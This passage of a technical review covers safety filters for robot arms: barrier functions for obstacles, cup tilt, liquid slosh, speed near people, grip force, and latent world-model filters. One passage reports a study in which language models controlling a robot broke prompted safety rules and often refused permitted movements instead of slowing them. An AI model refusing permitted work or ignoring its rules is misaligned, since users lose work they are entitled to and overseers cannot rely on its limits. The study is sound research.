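Numbers of that size can make the solver fail. In *SQ-CBF*, Zhao, Brunke and colleagues (2026) recorded two tasks on a real arm and recalculated the constraints from the superquadric formula. The values ranged from about 10⁵ to 10¹⁷, and the quadratic program had no solution in 27% of instances in one task and 52% in the other. It always had a solution when the barrier was the true distance. These failure rates may not apply to the 2024 system, because the test used the formula between two superquadrics, which is harder than using it between a superquadric and a point, as that system did. The formula took 57 ms for each pair of shapes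 and was never used to control the arm.

### Choosing a shape

An ellipsoid is the simplest choice, and *VLSA* uses ellipsoids for both the gripper and the obstacles. However, ellipsoids fit flat, rectangular objects badly. If the laptop measures 32 by 22 cm, its corner is at x = 0.16 m and y = 0.11 m, where the ellipse function above gives h = 0.18, so the filter would let the cup hang over the corner. A larger ellipse would cover the corners but block extra space along the sides. A superquadric with exponents of 4 covers the corners with the same widths as the original ellipse.

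The signed distance avoids the steepness problem because its slope is 1 almost everywhere. The slope jumps only where two parts of a surface are equally near, and those places take up no volume. The signed distance is the distance to the nearest surface, made negative inside the object. As *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) points out, the negative values allow the filter to drive a robot back out of an obstacle. A program can compute the signed distance for each pair of shapes or store it on a grid as a signed distance field.

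The signed distance between superquadrics has no simple formula. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace each superquadric with a polyhedron built from 40,000 surface points and use a standard collision algorithm. This takes 2.7 ms for about 800 pairs on 16 processor cores. An extra margin of less than a millimetre covers the approximation error.

The safety filter also needs a model of the robot's shape. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) models the robot with spheres and enforces 168 constraints at over 1,000 Hz. Zhao and colleagues found that this sphere model covers only 59% of the arm's volume and failed to prevent a collision in a simulated task of reaching into a basket. Cylinders and boxes covered 99% but added 45% extra volume, while superquadrics covered 97% and added 29%.

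Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a very large number of small, coloured ellipsoids, which software adjusts until their rendered image matches the camera's. *A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps* (Chen, Swann and colleagues, 2024) treats every ellipsoid as an obstacle for a drone. The filter discards roughly 99.9% of the constraints as irrelevant at any moment, so it can run 15 times a second on growing maps of 150,000 to 300,000 ellipsoids. A pilot repeatedly tried to hit obstacles and never did, though the drone sometimes crossed the safety margin by 1 to 4 mm. The researchers also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in multiples of an ellipsoid's widths, much as the laptop ellipse does, but it behaved too badly to include in the results.

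Khass, Cosse and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Active Perception and Control in 3D Gaussian Splatting Fields*, replace the many constraints with one smooth function that approximates the smallest safety margin over all M ellipsoids. It can underestimate that margin by up to ln(M)/β, where β sets the function's sharpness. With 200,000 ellipsoids and β = 100 per metre, this is 12 cm, a large error on a crowded table. Raising β to 1,000 per metre cuts the error to 1.2 cm but makes the function bend more sharply. They tested this in simulation. *Splat-CBF* (2026) continues this line of work for robots that explore while building the map. All these filters deal with surfaces, and the air above a laptop contains no ellipsoids, so a semantic rule about that space would still need its own region.

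Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, represent obstacles with a grid instead of fitted shapes. They divide the workspace into cells, mark the occupied ones from depth data, and solve Poisson's equation to get one smooth function that is zero on every obstacle and positive in free space. The filter evaluates this function at sample points on the arm, after enlarging the obstacles to allow for the gaps between points. The program also adds points around any object the gripper picks up. In simulation, the filter raised a learned policy's collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%. The earlier *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) used the same kind of function for a seven-joint arm among moving obstacles. A designer could add the laptop rule by marking the air above the laptop as occupied in a separate grid that applies only to the points on the cup.

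| Representation | Fit | Smoothness | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | Poor for boxes | Smooth, moderately steep | One short formula per object |
| Superquadric formula | Good for boxes and cylinders | Smooth, but extremely steep for sharp-edged shapes | Short for a point, 57 ms for a pair of shapes |
| Signed distance between superquadrics | The same, to within a millimetre | Slope of 1 | 800 pairs in 2.7 ms |
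| Gaussian splats | Fine detail if the map is accurate | Smooth for each ellipsoid | 15 updates a second with up to 300,000 ellipsoids |
| Poisson function | Limited by the cell size | Smooth over the whole scene | Rises sharply as the cells shrink |

The times come from different robots and computers, so only the large differences matter. For a table with a few dozen known hazards, superquadrics with signed distance look like the best compromise. A grid suits clutter that a short list of shapes can't describe.

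### When the map is wrong

A mapping error doesn't trigger any alarm in the filter, so engineers have to look for the symptoms in the map.

Kassab and colleagues found that small objects often merge with their neighbours, especially in methods that combine outlines from several images, such as ConceptGraphs. In their tests, roughly a tenth to a fifth of the points in ConceptGraphs' maps were labelled as a neighbouring object, because objects had merged or background had leaked into the image patch. If a phone merges with the book beneath it, the language model never evaluates the phone. An object that is too large or oddly shaped for its name is a sign of merging. Gu and colleagues report that small or thin objects are sometimes missing from the map entirely, leaving no sign of the error.

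Depth cameras measure transparent objects poorly because they rely on light that comes back from a surface, and glass lets much of it through. A drinking glass may therefore have a clear outline in the colour image but hardly any 3D points, or points that belong to the wall behind it. The fitted region is then too small or too far back. A program can catch many of these cases by comparing the area of the outline with the number of valid depth readings inside it.

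Maps also go out of date. If somebody slides the laptop 20 cm after the scan, the forbidden region stays where it was. ConceptGraphs can delete objects that the robot no longer observes in their old place, and *LOST-3DSG* (2026) tracks objects through changing scenes. For their experiments with moving obstacles, Zhao and colleagues used a motion-capture system that reported positions 200 times a second, which a home wouldn't have.

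Deleting unseen objects is dangerous when the gripper blocks the view. As the arm brings the cup towards the laptop, the hand and cup can hide the laptop from the camera, and a simple deletion rule would then remove the constraint just when it matters most. Depth readings can distinguish a hidden laptop from one that has been moved. If a reading passes through the laptop's old position and ends on the table behind it, the laptop is gone. If it ends at the gripper or cup, the laptop may still be there, and the program should keep the constraint.

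The shape fitted to a partly hidden object is also too small, because the fit includes only the visible points. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by matching the visible points to complete models of known objects. For an object without a model, the program can keep the points from earlier views and add a margin for position error.

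## Encoding limits on tilt, speed and handling

Forbidden regions restrict only where a held object can go. The arm can still tip a cup and spill its contents far from any laptop, or point a knife at someone from a permitted distance. Rules about tilt, speed, direction and force need barrier functions that depend on angles and velocities as well as positions.

### Keeping a cup upright

Let θ be the angle between the cup's axis and the vertical, and θmax the largest tilt the rule permits. A convenient barrier function is

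h = cos θ − cos θmax

which is positive while the cup tilts less than the limit. Its rate of change is ḣ = −sin θ · θ̇, where θ̇ is the speed at which the cup tips. A second Jacobian converts joint velocities into the hand's rotation, so ḣ is still linear in the command. The CBF condition ḣ ≥ −αh then becomes

θ̇ ≤ α (cos θ − cos θmax) / sin θ

Suppose the tilt limit is 15°, the cup is tilted at 10° and α = 2 per second. Then h = 0.9848 − 0.9659 = 0.0189 and sin θ = 0.1736, so the cup may tip further at no more than 0.22 radians, or about 12.5°, per second. The maximum rate falls to about 2° per second at 14° and to zero at 15°. The arm can always bring the cup back towards upright, and it can turn the cup freely about the vertical because that doesn't change θ.

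The simpler function h = θmax − θ would allow 10° per second at the same point, but it has a kink where the cup is upright, because tilting it in any direction increases θ. The cosine is smooth but hardly limits a nearly upright cup, permitting more than 220° per second at 1° of tilt.

Brunke and colleagues penalise fast rotation of the hand and deviation from its orientation at pick-up, rather than from the vertical. With a cup of water, the hand's median rotation speed was 75% lower than with a dry sponge. They chose a penalty because a hard constraint would more often have left the quadratic program without a solution. If the arm picks up a cup that is already leaning, the penalty discourages straightening it.

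### Liquids that slosh

A level cup can also spill if it speeds up or brakes too hard. *A Solution to Slosh-free Robot Trajectory Optimization* (2022) gives the basic relation:

(a_z + g) tan θ = a_x

where a_x and a_z are the cup's sideways and upward accelerations and g is gravity. Under steady acceleration, the liquid's surface in a level cup leans by the angle θ. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, calculate how far it may lean from the free space below the rim. In a cylinder of radius R, a surface that leans by β rises by R tan β at the wall. Their test container was 80 mm wide, so a limit of 5° corresponds to 3.5 mm of free space.

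If a liquid's surface may lean by at most 5°, the steady sideways acceleration can't exceed 0.86 m/s². A filter for a velocity-controlled arm can enforce this by limiting the change in commanded velocity between updates to 0.019 m/s, assuming 45 updates a second. If the acceleration begins abruptly, the surface overshoots like a pendulum and at first leans about twice as far, so the safe limit is closer to 0.43 m/s².

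A waiter keeps drinks from spilling by leaning the tray into the movement. *Geometric Slosh-Free Tracking for Robotic Manipulators* (2024) describes a controller that does the same, keeping the liquid's surface perpendicular to the total acceleration, including gravity. A filter that limits tilt from the vertical to 15° would block a larger lean, even though the lean prevents a spill. For fast motion, the filter should instead limit the angle between the cup's axis and the direction perpendicular to the liquid's surface. In slow motion, this angle is the same as the tilt.

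### Speed near a person

Industrial safety standards already include a speed limit that tightens with distance. Under the rule for speed and separation monitoring in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. Suppose the arm approaches at speed v, reacts after a time T_r and then brakes at a_s, while the person walks towards it at v_h. The distance d between them must satisfy

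d ≥ C + vT_r + v²/(2a_s) + v_h(T_r + v/a_s)

The margin C covers measurement errors, the next two terms are the arm's travel before it stops, and the last term is the person's travel in that time. Solving for v gives

v_max(d) = √(v_h² + (a_sT_r)² + 2a_s(d − C)) − a_sT_r − v_h

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use C = 0.25 m, T_r = 0.15 s, a_s = 2.5 m/s² and v_h = 1.6 m/s. With these values, the arm may approach at 1.41 m/s from 2 m away, 0.56 m/s from 1 m and 0.31 m/s from 0.75 m, and it must stand still at 0.49 m.

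The rule is cautious because it assumes the person is always walking towards the robot. If the person stood still, the limit at 1 m would be 1.60 m/s. Parma and colleagues replaced this assumption with a barrier function that uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest separation during a stop. In a long simulation, their preferred controller completed 789 laps of a pick-and-place task, compared with 41 under the standard rule. Part of the gain came from letting the arm swerve, which the standard controller could not do.

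When the language model answers "caution", Brunke and colleagues' filter replaces α(h) = h² with a quarter of that value, so the arm slows down earlier as it approaches the boundary of the safe set C. A semantic filter could instead make C depend on what the robot is holding, with a larger margin for a knife or a hot drink than for a sponge.

ISO/TS 15066 also permits contact if the robot moves slowly enough that the energy transferred in a collision stays below a threshold for the body part hit (*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, 2025). This limit is little help when the robot holds a knife, since a blade can injure at forces that would be harmless from a blunt tool.

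### Where a blade may point

*Object Handovers* (2020), a review of research on robots passing objects to people, recommends pointing a knife's tip away and offering the handle. To write this as a constraint, let b be a direction of length one from handle to tip, and p a direction of length one from the knife to the person. If the angle between them must be at least φ, then

h = cos φ − b·p

With φ = 60°, the knife may point sideways but not towards the person. For a handover, φ could be 150°, which turns the handle towards them.

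The robot controls only part of ḣ, because the direction p also changes when the person moves. Someone walking past at 1.6 m/s turns p by 46° per second at a distance of 2 m and by 183° per second at 0.5 m, which is about as fast as a robot wrist can turn. The angle rule therefore also needs a minimum distance.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) gives "do not hand the tool blade-first" as an example of a rule that is hard to encode deterministically. The angle is easy to encode once the robot knows which end is the blade. It is harder to recognise the blade on an unfamiliar tool and to decide when a movement counts as a handover, and a VLM can help with both.

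### Grip force and acceptable contact

A grip limit needs two barrier functions. One, F_max − F, keeps the grip force F below what the object can bear, and the other, F − F_min, keeps it high enough to prevent slipping. In the simplest friction model, F_min is the object's weight divided by the friction coefficient. If F_min is greater than F_max, no grip force is safe, and the robot should not lift the object that way.

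A fixed grip force works badly across different objects. *SAFE* (2026) compared three grip controllers in 46 trials each. A weak fixed grip succeeded in 71.7% of trials and mostly failed by letting the object slip, while a strong one succeeded in 60.9% and mostly failed by breaking the object. A controller that used an acoustic sensor to detect slips and fractures and adjusted its grip succeeded in 91.3%. A camera-based limit is therefore best used as a starting value that touch or sound sensing can correct.

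The arm may also have to touch objects it isn't holding, because a crowded shelf may have no collision-free path. Pushing a soft toy aside is much less serious than knocking over a glass. *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to assess which contacts are acceptable. The model receives an image with numbered objects, a list of their names and some general principles, and assigns each object a penalty from 0 to 10. In one scene, a toy bear got 3 and a wine glass 8.

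The program places these costs on a map of the table and treats objects with a cost of 5 or less as pushable. To work out which way to push an object, it samples pushes from points along the object's edge, with slightly different angles and distances, and checks whether the object would hit something else. A push towards a stack of bowls gets a high cost even if the pushed object is soft. The planner then searches for the lowest-cost sequence of moves, rotations and pushes, and tracks where each pushed object ends up.

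Ling and colleagues tested this in 20 simulated scenes. A run succeeded if the gripper reached its target, the costs of the touched objects totaled less than 10, contact lasted less than 100 seconds, and no object a person had marked unsafe moved 10 cm or more. LAPP, an earlier learned planner, needs a person to name the objects it may touch.

| Method in simulation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| IMPACT | 73.75% |
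| IMPACT with the cost of every object set to zero | 65.00% |
| IMPACT without the analysis of push directions | 57.50% |
| LAPP | 25.00% |
| IMPACT's planner with all contact forbidden | 15.75% |

The analysis of push directions added about 16 percentage points to the success rate, and the costs GPT-4o assigned added about 9. Even the 9 points may overstate GPT-4o's contribution, because one of the success criteria used its costs. On a real arm, IMPACT succeeded in 61% of trials, and LAPP succeeded in 49% with objects from its training images and 40% with new ones. The 25 people who compared videos preferred IMPACT's motions more often than the alternatives. Failures occurred when the arm got stuck on an object, when the gripper hit something before or while rotating, and when GPT-4o's costs didn't match people's preferences.

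IMPACT can't replace a safety filter because it plans a path and then follows it without checking for changes. A filter could still use IMPACT's costs by giving fragile objects a collision barrier and pushable ones a limit on contact force.

### Relative degree and torque-controlled arms

So far the arm's command has mostly been a velocity, which appears in ḣ when h depends on position or angle. Many arms take torques instead. A torque sets the joints' acceleration, so ḣ contains the current velocity but no command, and the filter can't enforce the CBF condition by choosing a torque. The command appears only in the second derivative of h. The relative degree of h is the number of times you have to differentiate it before the command appears.

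| Limit | Velocity-controlled arm | Torque-controlled arm |
|---|---|---|
| Position, tilt or blade direction | 1 | 2 |
| Speed near a person | 0, a direct limit on the command | 1 |
| Acceleration | A limit on the change between commands | 0 |

Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, apply the condition repeatedly. With relative degree 2, the filter first defines

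ψ = ḣ + α₁h

and then chooses a command that satisfies ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ. Keeping ψ at or above zero is the same as satisfying the original CBF condition. The guarantee covers only states in which both h and ψ are non-negative, as *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out, so the arm must start both outside the forbidden region and slowly enough.

Suppose a torque-controlled arm has a cup 0.10 m from the laptop's zone, with α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 5 per second. If the cup approaches at 0.30 m/s, ψ = −0.30 + 0.20 = −0.10, so the guarantee doesn't apply. At 0.15 m/s, ψ is 0.05, and the filter requires the cup to slow down by at least 0.05 m/s². If the motors can't brake as hard as required, no valid command exists. Xiao and Belta suggest scaling down the α functions, which makes the robot brake earlier and more gently.

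Another problem on these arms is that the command is multiplied by sin θ in the tilt barrier's second derivative, and sin θ is zero when the cup is upright. With the same α values and a 15° limit, an upright cup tipping faster than about 33° per second violates the barrier condition whatever torque the arm applies. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which no choice of α functions satisfies the condition. A separate limit on tipping speed, somewhat below 33° per second, avoids the problem if the wrist can brake quickly.

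### When constraints conflict

Two constraints can each be reasonable but impossible to satisfy together. Suppose an arm is carrying a nearly full cup towards a person at 0.5 m/s when the person steps forward. The separation rule requires the arm to brake at 2.5 m/s² and then retreat, but the cup must stay level and the liquid's surface may tilt only 5°, which limits braking to 0.86 m/s². No command satisfies both constraints, so the quadratic program has no solution.

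Hard braking stops the arm in 0.2 seconds and 5 cm, while gentle braking takes 0.58 seconds and 15 cm. In the extra 0.38 seconds, someone walking toward the arm at 1.6 m/s comes another 0.6 m closer. Leaning the cup by about 14° would keep the liquid steady during hard braking, but the rule that the cup must stay level forbids it. A rule that allowed this lean would remove part of the conflict between stopping quickly and not spilling.

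One remedy is a slack variable δ, which lets the program break a constraint at a price:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + ρδ subject to ḣ_cup ≥ −αh_cup − δ and δ ≥ 0

The constraint for the person is unchanged. If the penalty ρ is high enough, δ is zero whenever both constraints can be satisfied. Otherwise, the cup constraint is relaxed by as little as the penalty permits. If every constraint has slack, the solution can include a small intrusion into the person's space to reduce spilling.

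Strict priorities prevent that trade. The filter first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important rule, then holds it at that level while reducing the violation of the next rule, and so on. This takes several optimizations per update and requires a ranking of the rules. Bajrami and colleagues rank halting for a nearby person first and staying inside the workspace last. If the robot is carrying a cup of cold water, keeping its distance from a person clearly matters more than avoiding a spill. With boiling water the order is less clear, because a spill could scald the person the robot is backing away from. A VLM could help by identifying what is in the cup.

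The simplest response when the program has no solution is to stop. In that case, Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as the motors allow and temporarily relaxes the limit on how far the arm may stray from its path. In their real-world tests, h still became negative when a person moved quickly towards the arm, because the arm had to slow down before backing away.

A sudden stop can itself spill the cup. Hynninen and Kyrki built a spill-free emergency stop that models the liquid as a pendulum and heavily penalizes slack in the slosh limit. They compared it with an ordinary stop that smooths the braking without modelling the liquid. From one point in the motion, with the water 60 mm deep, the ordinary stop took 0.72 seconds and the water leaned 26.4°, while the spill-free stop took 0.99 seconds and the water leaned 5.0°. From another point, both took about 0.7 seconds, and the water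 leaned 8.9° with the ordinary stop and 5.7° with the spill-free one. Avoiding a spill may therefore lengthen the stop by about a quarter of a second or not at all. But the method treats all directions as equally hazardous, so the robot could move towards a person while stopping. It also assumes that the liquid is still when the stop begins.

For the cup and the person, it is most sensible to make separation a hard constraint, allow slack on the slosh limit, and brake as hard as possible if the problem still has no solution. The filter should log each use of slack, because a limit that is often exceeded may be set incorrectly.

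### Where the numbers come from

The instruction "keep it upright" doesn't specify a maximum tilt angle. In Brunke and colleagues' system, the language model chooses only between "constrained rotation" and "free rotation", and the designers set the strength of the penalty. Somebody has to choose the limit in a tilt barrier, such as 15°, and the filter will enforce it just as strictly if it is poorly chosen.

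*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks simulated robots for unsafe motion, using 15° of tilt as a cautious stand-in for spilling and 30° as a severe violation. Its contact force limit is 200 N, based on ISO/TS 15066, with an alternative of 50 N for fragile objects. The researchers state that these values are not certified safety limits. They switch the tilt rule off for sealed containers and for tasks such as putting a bottle in a wine rack, which requires about 60° of tilt. The exemption lasts for the whole task, so the benchmark would miss a dangerous tilt on the way to the rack.

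For a cup, a tilt limit calculated from geometry is better than a general threshold. If the cup has a radius of 40 mm and the water is 10 mm below the rim, it starts to spill at 14°, so a 15° limit is too loose. If the water is 20 mm below the rim, the cup can tilt to about 27°. If the camera can measure the fill level, the program could calculate the angle, and a VLM would only have to recognise an open container of liquid.

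Grip force is harder to calculate because it depends on weight and friction, which a camera can't measure. *DeliGrasp* (2024) had a language model estimate an object's mass, friction coefficient and stiffness. In *Exp-Force*, Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer models estimate the force itself. They measured the smallest force that lifted each of 129 objects, then asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate it from one photograph and a description of the gripper. The models' average errors were between 1.14 and 1.86 N. For a champagne glass that needed 1.0 N, the estimates ranged from 3.6 to 7.0 N.

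The models usually recognised the object. They then guessed a friction coefficient and applied a textbook formula for rigid fingers, although the gripper's soft fingers held much better. When Shang and colleagues added a few measured examples of similar objects to the prompt, the errors fell to between 0.43 and 0.56 N. In 150 real grasps with Gemini 3 Flash, the share of suitable forces rose from 63% to 87%. Excessive forces fell from 34% to 1%, but insufficient ones rose from 3% to 11%. These results concern the force needed to lift an object. Shang and colleagues did not measure the force that would break it, which is needed to set F_max.

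Even with a limit in its prompt, a language model may not apply it correctly. Bajrami and colleagues put rules in the prompt, including a 30% speed cap within 1 m of a person and a halt within 0.5 m, and ran four models through sessions of 100 commands. Over five sessions with full conversation history, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them 4 times, GPT-4o-mini 19 times and the small open model Qwen3 8B 156 times.

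The models also refused movements that the rules allowed. In each session, the correct response was to slow the movement to 30% on 17 occasions. Gemini did so fewer than two times per session on average and mostly refused to move the rest of the time. All four models were small or older, and stronger ones may do better. But the cloud models typically took four to six seconds per command, and filters are already good at capping speed. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing such limits with deterministic software.

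## Learning a filter for hazards that have no simple formula

A limit on distance, tilt, speed or force becomes a formula once somebody has chosen the numbers. A rule against spilling sweets from an open bag is harder to write as a formula, because the bag is soft, the camera can't see the sweets inside it, and whether they fall out depends on where the gripper holds the bag and how sharply it pulls. But anyone can tell from a photograph that there are sweets on the table. A latent safety filter uses such judgements to learn from camera images which situations lead to a spill, and it overrides the nominal policy before the robot gets into one.

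### From images to a filter in four steps

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents such a filter, LatentSafe, for a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles.

The first step is to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the cameras will show after each command. An encoder turns the images into a list of numbers called the latent state, z, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the last few states and the command. The training data were 1,300 recorded movements: 1,000 random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 lifts with a spill.

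Next, the researchers hand-labeled the images that showed a spill. They trained a small network, the classifier ℓ(z), to output a negative number for these images and a positive number for the rest.

The third step finds the states from which a spill is unavoidable. It applies reachability analysis to the latent state:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the state that the world model predicts after command u. For example, let C be a state with sweets on the table and ℓ(C) = −1. In state B, the gripper has just yanked up the closed end of the bag. Nothing has fallen yet, so ℓ(B) = 0.5, but every command leads to C. V(B) is therefore −1, the smaller of 0.5 and −1. In state A, before the yank, ℓ(A) = 0.8 and the arm can still lower the bag to a state with V = 0.9, so V(A) = 0.8.

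The latent state for the bag has about 98,000 numbers, far too many to compute V on a grid. Reinforcement learning therefore approximates V and trains a safety policy to keep V high. This training happens entirely inside the world model's predictions, so it causes no further spills.

In the last step, the override, the world model predicts the result of the nominal command fifteen times a second. If V of the predicted state is above 0.3, the command goes through. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. In the example, the filter would block the yank at A, although the image at B would still look harmless.

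### Results on a car, some blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known exact answer, in which a simulated car drives at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. From 250 starting states in which the car could still avoid the obstacle, the image-based safety policy kept it safe in 240, compared with 246 for a policy trained with the car's true position. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter wrongly treated states as unsafe if the car needed to turn right to avoid the obstacle.

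In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a collision barrier would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier turned negative at step 28, when they had fallen. The baselines were the nominal policy, whose training had already penalised toppling, and SQRL, a filter that estimates the risk of failure and intervenes when that risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

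| Method, 50 runs each | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| LatentSafe | 80% | 20% | 0% |

On the real arm, the researchers filtered a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it did not prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's. These bags are stiffer, and the researchers suspect that the encoder encoded them as similar to the Skittles bags while the world model predicted their motion wrongly.

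Switching to the safety policy at the last moment can leave the robot stuck. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) ran a bag-lifting policy 60 times from three starting positions. It spilled in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the arm stalled. A filter that applied a CBF condition to V also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%.

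The CBF version needed different training. The output of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier is almost flat until the edge of the failure set and then drops sharply, so V gives little indication of which of two commands is safer. The researchers used the same labels as before but penalised steep slopes during training. Without this penalty, the CBF filter did no better than the switching filter. They also trained V on the nominal policy's commands, because the safety policy's cautious commands seldom resemble them. The resulting condition can't be handled as a quadratic program, so the filter samples up to 7,600 commands in about 10 ms and picks one that satisfies the condition and is close to the nominal command.

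### Hazards missing from the latent state

A latent filter can act only on information that the latent state contains. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot arm that had to keep a pan of wax on a hotplate from heating above 72 °C. With an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an added thermal camera, it lifted the pan every time. A third version used the thermal camera only during training, to teach the world model to predict thermal images from colour ones. It also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at more variable temperatures and often earlier than necessary, because the colour camera still couldn't measure the heat.

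Sometimes a camera can show a failure but not the conditions that cause it. Kim and colleagues had the arm tip an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused spills. After the researchers tightened the threshold using recorded spills, the full bottle spilled in only 14% of trials, but the filter also let the arm pour from the empty bottle in only 18%. With a touch sensor on the finger, the full bottle still spilled in 14% of trials, but the arm could pour from the empty one in 60%.

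The encoder can also discard something that is plainly visible. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. They compared three places to use the safety labels and set each filter to accept about 2% of all hazardous pushes.

| Where the safety labels enter | Safe pushes refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted |
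|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of a finished world model | 30% | 15% |
| The training of the world model itself | 32% | 12% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety | 16% | 3% |

The researchers also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The first filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the third distinguished them in 86% of pairs. The images showed the block, but training the encoder to predict the next latent state did not require it to retain the block's position. The overall miss rate of 2% would not have revealed this problem, so developers should measure misses separately for each type of hazard. The test covers only one simulated task, but a separate safety encoder looks like the best starting point.

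### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

A world model still produces a prediction when a command leads somewhere its training data never covered, and the prediction can look normal. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car entering a forbidden area that was absent from the data. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive in.

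Their system, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. They tend to agree where data were plentiful and diverge elsewhere. With u as the disagreement, ε as a threshold set by conformal calibration and κ as a positive scaling factor, UNISafe replaces the classifier's output with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

This value is negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the networks disagree too much. The rest of the method stays the same, so the safety policy also learns to avoid situations that would force the robot into unfamiliar states. The method must measure disagreement for the state and command together, because a predicted state can look familiar even when the prediction is wrong.

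Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that pulled the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. The policy failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with LatentSafe and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% for LatentSafe, and intervened in about 38% of steps, compared with 7% for LatentSafe. For a test on a real Jenga tower, they trained the system on 720 recordings, 90 of them failures, and then replayed 50 command sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower again fell less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe.

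The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction, and UNISafe does not protect against this. *When World Models Lie* describes a filter that compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. When the two differ, the filter widens a range of plausible errors, and it uses the lowest V in that range. It can therefore respond to a failing model, but only after the first errors have appeared.

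### Changing the constraint without retraining

LatentSafe has to compute a new V for every new constraint. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training one filter that takes the constraint as an image. For example, a user might supply a picture of sweets lying in a part of the table that should stay clear, and the filter treats any state too similar to the picture as a failure.

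Comparing raw latent states worked badly because they also reflect details unrelated to the hazard. The researchers therefore trained a small network, the projector, to make similarity follow the distance between objects. A calibrated threshold determines when two states are too similar. During training, the program uses random images from the world model's data as constraints, so V learns to take the constraint as an extra input.

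In a car simulation, AnySafe's safety policy avoided failure from 92.4% of safe starting states, compared with 90.8% for a latent filter trained on a single fixed constraint. Without the projector, AnySafe's rate fell to 83.6%. In a test on a real robot arm sweeping sweets with a brush, the researchers trained separate filters for three places, and AnySafe also handled a region between those places that none of the separate filters detected.

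AnySafe can adapt only to images from the world model's training data, and the projector needs measured object positions as labels. An image also doesn't specify what makes the scene unsafe. In the sweeping task, the projector compares positions, so given an image of a broken glass, the filter would avoid that place rather than avoid breaking glasses.

Words can be more specific. In a test of the sentence-based filter from *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, the sentence forbade touching one of two objects, and a controller steered the arm towards each in turn. The arm touched the permitted object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%, so the filter responded to the wording. With objects new to the filter, the arm touched the forbidden one in 52% of runs.

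### Labels from a vision-language model

Hand-labelling thousands of images is slow, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a VLM could do it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests eleven VLMs on 250 images of failures and 250 of non-failures. A failure was any disturbance of a named object, from contact to toppling.

| Model | Failures recognised | Non-failures recognised |
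|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% |

The test was hard because the models had to judge a single moment without seeing where the object had been before, and newer models may do better. Still, the researchers decided against VLM labels and used labels from the simulator, which would not be available in a real kitchen. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) also used simulator labels.

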